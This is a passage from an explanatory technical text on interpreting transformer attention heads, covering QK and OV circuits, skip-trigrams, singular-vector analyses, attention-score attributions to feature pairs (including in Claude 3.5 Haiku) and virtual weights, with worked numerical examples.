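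The score is the destination's first coordinate times the source's second coordinate. The head writes twice the sum of the source's coordinates into the second coordinate of the destination. Suppose the text has three positions and we want the head's output at the last one, whose stream is (2, 0) and whose query is therefore 2:

| Source position | Stream | Key | Score | Weight | $W_{OV}\,x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
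| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.787 | (0, 2) |
| 3 (itself) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 4) |

The attention weights are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their sum, 9.39. The head adds the weighted sum of the last column, about (0, 2.21), to the stream at position 3. Positions 1 and 2 have the same vector in that column, but the head attends to position 2 over seven times as much as to position 1. Positions 1 and 3 get equal weight, but position 3 contributes twice as much. Where a head attends and what it copies can therefore change independently.

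### What $A \otimes W_{OV}$ means

To write the output at all positions at once, put the streams side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. The head's output is then

$$W_{OV}\, X\, A^T$$

The matrix on the left transforms each column separately, and the matrix on the right mixes the columns. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer whichever product we calculate first. In the example, averaging the three streams first gives (0.320, 0.787), and multiplying by $W_{OV}$ then gives the same (0, 2.21).

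Elhage and colleagues write this operation as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, a tensor product, where $A$ acts across positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Operations of this kind combine by a simple rule, $(A\otimes W)(B\otimes V) = AB\otimes WV$. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the three steps of computing values, mixing them and projecting the result become

$$(I\otimes W_O)(A\otimes I)(I\otimes W_V) = A\otimes W_OW_V$$

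### Models with no layers and with one

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token and then unembeds it, so its logits are one column of the matrix $W_U W_E$. It can't use any earlier token, so the best it can do is learn *bigram* statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. Because the stream is narrower than the vocabulary, it can only approximate the full table of these statistics. The unembedding should not be expected to undo the embedding, because the task is to predict the next token rather than repeat the current one.

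Now add one layer of attention heads and no MLP. The model is a product of three steps, and multiplying it out gives one term for each route from input to output:

$$(I\otimes W_U)\Big(I + \sum_h A^h\otimes W^h_{OV}\Big)(I\otimes W_E) = I\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h\otimes \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)$$

This is *path expansion*. A model with twelve heads has thirteen paths, one through each head and a direct path that skips them all. The direct path is the bigram table again. In trained models it tends to hold the bigram statistics that the other paths miss, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

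Elhage and colleagues studied models of this kind, mostly with twelve heads of width 64. Their models add position information only when computing queries and keys, so positions affect the attention pattern but not the content that a head copies. The head terms then contain two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

| Table | Formula | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
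| Expanded QK | $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | the score a destination token gives to a source token, position aside |
| Expanded OV | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | how much a source token, at full attention, changes the logit of an output token |

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head width, so two narrow matrices with about 6.4 million numbers in total can store it. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) derives the same formula for single-layer models and lets the two tables have different ranks. The capacity of these models depends more on the rank of the OV table than on the rank of the QK table.

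### Freezing the attention pattern

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in such a model. To remove it, researchers freeze each head's attention pattern at the values observed on a given text, just as they freeze the normalisation scale. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and each source token adds its own contribution to them through each head.

A frozen attention pattern gives the exact output for the text it came from, but it can give the wrong output when the text changes. In the worked example, suppose the stream at position 2 changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2). If the attention weights stay fixed, only what the head copies changes, and the second coordinate of the output rises from 2.21 to 3.79. In the real head, where it attends changes too. The score for position 2 rises from 2 to 4, which raises its attention weight to 0.965 and the second coordinate of the output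 to 3.96.

### Reading skip-trigrams from the tables

Together, the two tables connect three tokens: a source, a destination that attends to it, and an output whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a *skip-trigram*, because any number of tokens can stand between the source and the destination. For example, when "K" comes somewhere after "Israel", one of their models raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

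They found such patterns by searching the tables for large entries. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, in which a source token raises its own logit where it could plausibly follow the current token. Some of this copying makes up for the way the tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph". A head can attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

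The entries are hard to interpret on their own. An entry may be near zero only because another head does the same job. Scores also can't be compared between destination tokens, because softmax is applied separately to each destination's scores. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression. Every step of the calculation is understandable, but there is too much of it to keep in mind.

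The tables do explain some strange mistakes. A head's effect on an output is the product of a number that depends on the source and destination and a number that depends on the source and output. No part of it depends on the destination and output together. Suppose that "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4, and that "keep" at full attention adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay":

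| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep … at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also the errors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". It favours "mind" by the same ratio after both prepositions. The direct path can lower "mind" after "at", but only by the same amount whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy.

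A second head could fix the problem by handling one of the two phrases separately. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes how, when more phrases share a source token than there are heads, the model may have to spread several phrases over the same heads.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

The expanded OV table, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues use its eigenvalues to summarize how much the head copies. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens $v$ that the table only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, the combination raises its own logits. Its tokens might be plural nouns or different spellings of one word. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues suggests copying.

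The calculation takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving $W_U W_O$ from the front of the product to the back gives $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 × 64.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree, which agreed with an inspection of the tables. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that each token raises its own logit. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens with the table

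$$M = \begin{bmatrix}4&-3\\2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive. But the diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit, and the second token lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because eigenvectors need not be at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so the test measures copying on average over the vocabulary.

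Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal directly, and its entries were mostly positive. No single number is enough to decide whether a head copies, partly because "copying" is vague. In slightly larger models, they found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose pronouns and verb forms but do not repeat any particular word. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also bases a spectral analysis of small models on the two vocabulary tables.

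### Is a one-layer model just a set of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This is false if it means that the model adds up a fixed contribution from each skip-trigram, because attention weights sum to one, so the weight on one source depends on the scores of all the others. In the worked example, adding another source with a score of 2 would cut the weight on position 2 from 0.787 to 0.440 without changing that position's table entry.

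This dependence lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. If each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F, we need

$$a+c>0, \qquad b+d>0, \qquad a+d<0, \qquad b+c<0$$

where each small letter is the contribution of the matching capital, and any constant from Q is already included in $a$ and $b$. The first two inequalities give $a+b+c+d>0$ and the last two give $a+b+c+d<0$, so no choice of contributions works.

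Two attention heads can solve it. One head gives B a very high attention score from Q but writes nothing when it attends to B. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. If the text starts with A instead, the head attends to C or D, raising T for C and F for D. The other head treats A this way, so it writes almost nothing after A, and after B it raises F for C and T for D.

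A language model could do the same. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might stay inactive in program code by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone looking for large OV entries would find the noun associations but miss the role of the Python keywords. Critics conclude that an entry can't be understood without knowing the other entries and which tokens tend to occur together.

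One of the framework's authors accepted the example and replied that it shows skip-trigrams competing for attention. The author compared QK scores to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one, but the affinities are still correct and useful to know. The author added that "independent" skip-trigram models in the paper meant that the heads work independently of each other, not that the skip-trigrams within a head do. The author also prefers explanations that don't depend on particular texts, since they can still hold on unusual input.

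The critics are right about what the model can compute, and the original wording made the stronger reading easy to infer. The tables and the softmax together still determine the model's behaviour exactly, but a pair of large entries does not imply a fixed effect on the prediction. It is less clear how much this matters in trained language models. In an informal test, bigrams and skip-trigrams described one such model only moderately well. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculates that treating one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams has also misled later researchers studying how computation is divided among heads.

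### Singular vectors: the directions a head reads and writes

In deeper models, the stream contains more than token embeddings, so a table of tokens no longer describes everything a head reads. Another way to summarise the matrices is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple pieces. For a head of width 64,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_k$ a source stream contains, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The directions $v_k$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_k$. The head in the worked example has only one piece, which reads the direction (0.707, 0.707) and writes along (0, 1) with a strength of 2.83. Splitting $W_{QK}$ in the same way turns the score into a sum of matches between a destination direction and a source direction:

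$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

In 2022, researchers projected the directions that heads in GPT-2 medium write in onto the vocabulary and found that the top tokens for a direction often shared a theme. One late head had separate directions for words about writing, recordings and social media. A head's strongest direction often gave only very common words. The method worked much less well on QK matrices. Deleting a direction related to fire from a head made the model less likely to predict "fire" after a prompt that called for it, but deleting one direction was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

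If two strengths are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. If the strengths are nearly equal, a small change to the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle, so their individual meanings may be arbitrary.

The singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ can line up with features, the directions that stand for particular properties. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) showed this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* by training a toy model in which they could observe the features directly. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its head had to attend whenever one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. After training, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. When the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and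 20 pairs to match, all the pairs lined up with singular vectors.

They also proved that for a single pair, the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt to reduce interference from the other features. When they made the toy features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

The features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that if a head attends to a token because of a few features, only a few terms of the score should matter. They studied heads that help Pythia-160M complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and compared the score of the attended token with the average score of the others. One to four terms were typically enough to reach the full difference. This count can miss large terms that cancel, but a separate measure of sparsity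 also improved during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the improvement. This is good evidence that the directions are special, but not that each one represents a single recognisable concept. Some heads also showed much less sparsity.

The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. A weak direction can still matter if the streams have large components along it. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared transformer weights with random matrices and found signs of learning in both the largest and the smallest singular values. Looking only at a head's strongest directions can therefore miss what drives its attention.

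A single head can also perform several functions. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions and finds independent computations within one component. Other researchers use singular vectors to trace connections between heads in different layers.

The directions are easier to label in CLIP because it represents images and captions in a shared space. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) described each writing direction in the last four layers of a CLIP image model as a combination of a few phrases, using only the weights, without running the model on any images. One direction combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another combined phrases about winter. Replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions from phrases barely changed the model's accuracy.

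They then edited the model to classify birds shown against misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. A language model picked out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set their singular values to zero:

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
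| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random directions shows that the labels are informative about what the directions do. The advantage over removing whole heads is much smaller. Strengthening relevant directions improved accuracy on three classification tasks, but by at most one percentage point.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to both circuits in language models in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. In their account, a head passes information only if the destination and source match a pair of QK directions and the source also has a component along an OV reading direction. They had a language model label the three strongest directions of each kind in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, one QK pair matches words about festivals with words about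 months and holidays, and an OV direction reads references to Halloween and pumpkin spice. The head moves information from "Halloween" to a later "pumpkin", which may help the model distinguish a decoration from a vegetable. Another QK pair in the same head responds to places and abbreviations such as "NY".

Many labels predicted well which texts would activate a direction, but many other directions received a score of zero. Cho and colleagues warn that even a label that predicts well doesn't prove a direction is meaningful, because automatic labelling can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. They therefore also tested the festival pair by setting its singular value to zero, which weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

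## How can an attention score be split among the components that produced it?

An attention score depends on two residual streams, one at the destination and one at the source. Each stream is a sum of component outputs, so the score is a sum over pairs of components, one that wrote to the destination and one that wrote to the source. Researchers can use these pairs to study why a head attended to one token rather than another, which they can't explain if they treat the attention pattern as fixed. The result is harder to interpret than a split logit because it has many more terms and because softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at all source positions.

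### A sum over pairs

The score $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in each stream as long as the other stays fixed. Let $c_a(i)$ be the vector that component $a$ wrote at position $i$. Writing both streams as sums and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b c_a(i)^T\, W_{QK}\, c_b(j)$$

A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads the embedding and the outputs of eleven layers with thirteen components each. That makes 144 vectors on both the query side and the key side, so a single score has $144^2 = 20{,}736$ terms. Their sum equals the score exactly if we freeze the normalisation scales at both positions and count any biases as extra components.

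Take the head of width 1 again, whose score is the destination's first coordinate times the source's second. It gave a score of 2 to the destination (2, 0) and the source (0, 1). Suppose that the embedding and one earlier head wrote each of these streams:

| | Embedding at source, (0, 0.25) | Earlier head at source, (0, 0.75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding at destination, (1.5, 0) | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
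| Earlier head at destination, (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

More than half of the score comes from the destination's embedding paired with what the earlier head wrote at the source. Researchers call it *K-composition* when an earlier head's output enters the keys, and *Q-composition* when it enters the queries. The 0.375 in the lower right involves both.

Each term belongs to a pair of components, so there is no unique way to divide the score among single components. Deleting the earlier head's output at the source lowers the score by 1.5, and deleting it at the destination lowers the score by 0.5. Deleting it at both lowers the score by 1.625 rather than 2, because the first two figures each include the shared 0.375.

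### Terms that softmax ignores

As with logits, adding the same amount to every source's score doesn't change the attention weights after softmax, so a large term may explain nothing about them. Suppose a component writes (0, 3) at all three positions in the example. Every key rises by 3 and every score by 6, so the scores go from 0, 2 and 0 to 6, 8 and 6, and the weights stay at 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. Yet the largest term in the score for position 2 would be the new component's product with the destination's embedding, which is 4.5, four times the largest original term.

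To remove such terms, we can split each source's stream into the average over all sources, $\bar x$, and its deviation from that average:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\,\bar x + x_i^T W_{QK}\,(x_j - \bar x)$$

The first part is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax. We can split the second part further by writing the destination's stream as its average over many texts plus a remainder. The term with the average shows which sources the head scores higher regardless of the destination, and the term with the remainder shows how this particular destination changes those scores.

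Even a centred score does not determine the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. A complete explanation must therefore include why the head scored those positions low, and the decisive term may be a negative one at a position that received almost no attention. But large differences between low scores barely change the attention weights. If the other scores are 2 and 0, raising a third from −10 to −5 still leaves it with less than 0.1% of the attention.

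Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for a quantity that takes account of rivals but still splits into terms. Their poster for that work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines *relative attention* as the score of a source minus the average score of the $n-1$ others:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j} s_{ik}$$

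Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits over the same pairs of components, and any term that is the same for all sources cancels. It is always positive when the source gets more than an equal share of the attention, $1/n$, but it can also be positive when the source gets less. If three sources have scores of 1, 3 and −10, the first has a relative attention of 1 − (−3.5) = 4.5 but a weight of only 0.12. The third score greatly lowers the average of the other two, even though softmax gives that position almost no weight.

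### Features in place of components

A list of component pairs says where a score came from but not what the head matched, since one head or MLP layer can write several kinds of information at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, therefore replaced the components with features, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns from the model's streams. If $z_f(i)$ is how active feature $f$ is at position $i$ and $d_f$ is its direction, then

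$$x_i = \sum_f z_f(i)\, d_f + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error, the part of the stream that the features miss. Substituting this on both sides gives what the researchers at Anthropic call *QK attributions*:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f\sum_g z_f(i)\,z_g(j)\; d_f^T W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

The product $d_f^T W_{QK}\, d_g$ depends only on fixed weights, and the activations determine how much it contributes to the attention score on a given text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates weights from activations in the same way, by giving each feature its own fixed query vector and key vector in every head.

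The expansion adds up to the true score only because it includes the error terms, and whatever share of the score falls in those terms is unexplained. The key-side bias is the same at every position, so its terms cancel in the softmax, apart from differences in the normalisation scale. The query-side bias multiplies the features at each source position, so it raises the score for some source features more than others, whichever features are active at the query position.

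QK attributions explain one head's scores, but a researcher first has to know which heads to examine. Anthropic's earlier *attribution graphs* map how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They froze the attention patterns and added up the influence of all heads, so an edge from one token to another recorded neither which head carried it nor why that head attended there. Kamath and colleagues separate the heads with a *head loading*. For a source feature $f$ at position $j$ and a target feature $g$ one layer later at position $i$, the loading of head $h$ is

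$$z_f(j)\; z_g(i)\;\big(d_g^T\, W_{OV}^h\, d_f\big)\; A^h_{ij}$$

A head gets a high loading only if it attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something like the target feature. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP layer and the residual stream.

Restricting edges to neighbouring layers keeps the calculation manageable. Information can pass between features several layers apart through many different sequences of heads. With twelve heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid tracing all these routes by describing the stream in terms of features at every layer. However, they lose the linear treatment of MLP layers that their earlier graphs had, so the attributions through those layers may apply only to the prompt being analysed.

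### What Claude 3.5 Haiku matched

The first test was *induction*, in which a model repeats a sequence it has seen before. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph showed only that information had moved from the first "Sally" to the answer. The QK attributions of the heads with high loadings showed that, from the second "Aunt", these heads attended more strongly to names in general and also to the names of aunts and uncles.

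The second preference requires the "Sally" token to carry the information that Sally is an aunt. A different group of heads had copied this information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices instead of streams, reports a similar pairing for induction between a query component labelled "names" and a key component labelled "token followed a name". Ablating both suppressed the induction pattern.

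To test their account, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This shows that the features affected the answer through the attention scores, since the intervention did not change the information the heads could copy from "Sally".

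The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads. This attention may also be spread over many heads from the start. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model and allowed each feature to use a mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

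A variant about "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one score can combine separate matches. At the second "Mary", where the model has to predict "Sue", "Mary" features matched features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, were weak. A head of width 1 could not produce this pattern, because every term would be a number from the query side times a number from the key side. In a two-by-two table of such terms, the products of the two diagonals must be equal, as in the worked example, where 0.375 × 0.375 = 1.125 × 0.125. Two strong matches with weak cross terms therefore need at least two independent directions.

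The second case was the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est*, which Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of heads whose scores involved "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model became much less likely to predict "grand", and its predictions shifted towards "petit" and synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

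In the third case, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The heads that carried the letter B to the answer attended to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945. Much of this attention came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating a multiple-choice question strengthened the tendency. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further runs, added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed accordingly. They could not work out how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

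A related case concerned yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found little evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model retrieves the right colour and compares it with the stated one. One group of heads, which they call *concordance heads*, gave higher scores when the colour and the fruit matched, and another group, *discordance heads*, gave higher scores when they did not. Injecting a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, using a feature for numbers five apart. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This pattern supports the account without relying on features.

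These interventions are good evidence for the matches they test, but each case uses only a handful of prompts, and the same heads may do other things elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues call even the picture with two independent matches "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other pairs contribute too. They also left out position, although when a prompt mentions several aunts, the model should presumably attend to the latest one. Most importantly, the method explains scores but not how positions compete for attention. A researcher can inspect the negative terms at other positions, but has to find the important ones by hand.

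### Cutting down the number of pairs

With thousands of features on each side, a full table has millions of pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project from early 2024, tried to learn which pairs matter. The researchers trained one set of 2,400 features for queries and another for keys on each of three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained the features mainly to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the queries and keys, which avoids using features to represent score differences that nearly disappear after the softmax.

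Multiplying the two sets of features through all twelve heads gives a table of about 69 million entries per layer. An entry's size is a poor guide to its importance, because some features are rarely strong and some pairs never occur together in a text. The researchers therefore trained a mask that removes pairs as long as the attention pattern remains accurate. It removed more than 99.9% of the entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. That percentage is inflated because 80–95% of the features had stopped responding to anything during training. Among the remaining features, the mask removed 80–90% of the pairs.

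One surviving pair was the strongest for attention to names in both head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.7, a negative name mover. These heads have opposite effects on a name's logit, so it makes sense that they attend for the same reason but differ in what they write. Another pair matched a query feature, active on a large share of tokens, with a key feature for the marker at the beginning of a text. Heads often attend to that marker when there is nothing useful to copy, so this pair may act as an off switch. Many other pairs remained unexplained.

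Jermyn and colleagues proposed a more drastic restriction, which they call *QK diagonalization*. Each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same index, so a thousand features on each side give a thousand terms instead of a million.

Researchers who already know what a head might be matching can test for it directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. To isolate matching by identity, Lee and colleagues averaged the products of query and key vectors, $q\,k^T$, over cases where the key belonged to the requested object's box, then subtracted the same average for keys that belonged to another object's box.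 This cancels what the two averages share, and the singular vectors of the difference span the directions that encode identity. The same procedure with matching and non-matching places in the list gives the directions for order.

They could then split the query, and with it every score, into three parts:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}$$

Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. In one example, the head relied more on identity, though this may only be because identity had more dimensions. The split also showed sizeable terms favouring the wrong boxes, which can be hidden in the final attention pattern. When Lee and colleagues swapped both kinds of information between the keys of two boxes, most of the attention moved to the other box, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect. The remainder term shows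 how much of a score the two properties fail to explain. However, if the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property comes first in the calculation.

Another approach splits the weights and leaves the streams whole. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide each weight matrix of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They train the pieces so that only a few are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given input. An attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece. One pair detects the word "it" followed by a verb like "is". The pieces typically span several heads, which again suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit for explaining attention.

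### Sparse sums along singular directions

The singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ split a score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms, without extra training or a list of properties to look for. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) separated these terms into signal and noise. The noise is the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and the signal is the rest. If the terms are 6, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four add up to zero, so the signal is the single term 6, which equals the whole score.

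On sentences like the one about Mary and John, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually counted as signal, and often only two or three. The number varied with the head's function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one pair of directions, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used many more, which is expected if it has to compare everything about two tokens. This count, like the similar one for Pythia-160M, can miss large terms that cancel.

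Franco and Crovella then asked which earlier heads had written along the signal directions. When they used all 64 directions, many heads seemed to contribute to the scores of the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention did not stand out. When they used only the signal directions, the S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, also appeared for 9.9. Removing such a signal usually reduced the model's preference for the right name, and strengthening it usually increased it. These edits changed the stream very little, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the stream before and after.

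Their 2025 work turned this into a search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, that account for a head's attention to a given source. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to that source. Relative attention made the search manageable but could mislead in the way described above. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced relative attention with the attention weight itself. They treat every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate and estimate how much each one raises the weight after softmax. They then remove the strongest candidates one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold.

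Repeating this for the heads that wrote each signal traces a graph back through the model, using one run on one prompt. The new graphs are much smaller than those based on relative attention. On the task with the two names, the average graph shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. So many of the earlier connections were not needed to explain why the heads attended where they did.

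The graphs also differ between prompts that look alike. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", and the name mover head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, and head 9.9 uses more general cues about sentence structure instead. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would merge the two mechanisms.

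The labels deserve some caution. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model matched its label more often to texts that activate the signal than to random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The threshold for stopping the search is a rule of thumb. The trace ends when an MLP layer supplies the signal, because the method cannot determine which earlier components caused the layer to write it.

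## What are virtual weights, and how do heads compose through Q, K and V?

Every component reads from and writes to the stream with fixed matrices, so researchers can also study the connections between components without running the model. Elhage and colleagues multiply a later component's reading matrix by an earlier component's writing matrix. They call the product *virtual weights* because it acts like weights that connect the two components directly, although the model does not store it. An attention head reads the stream through separate matrices for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can connect to it in three ways. These connections let pairs of heads do things that no single head can, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

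### Connecting distant layers

Take the MLP layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. If $g$ is the list of neuron activations in layer 1, that layer writes $W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} g$ to the stream. The neurons in layer 10 read the stream with $W_{\text{in}}^{(10)}$, so layer 1 contributes

$$W_{\text{in}}^{(10)}\big(W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}\, g\big) = \big(W_{\text{in}}^{(10)} W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}\big)\, g$$

to their input. The matrix in brackets on the right has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, with one virtual weight for each pair of neurons. It contains nothing from layers 2 to 9, because those layers only add to the stream. If we freeze the normalisation scale, the formula is therefore the same for neighbouring layers as for layers at opposite ends of the model.

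Suppose a neuron in layer 1 writes (3, 1) and a neuron in layer 10 reads with the weights (2, −1). Their virtual weight is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, so each unit of activation in the first neuron adds 5 to the second neuron's input. If a head in layer 5 responds to each unit of that activation by writing (−2, 1), it adds −5 and cancels the effect. The virtual weight is still 5, since it describes only the direct connection.

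A large virtual weight can also be a side effect of training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer model in virtual weights. They trained a separate network to imitate the MLP layer, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Listing every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. These connections share a stream only 256 numbers wide, so training cannot set each one independently. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

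A virtual weight shows how strongly one component can affect another, but Turner and colleagues needed real text to find out which connections the model uses. When they removed the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest estimated effect on the model's predictions, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest 70% by size did much more damage.

### Queries, keys and values

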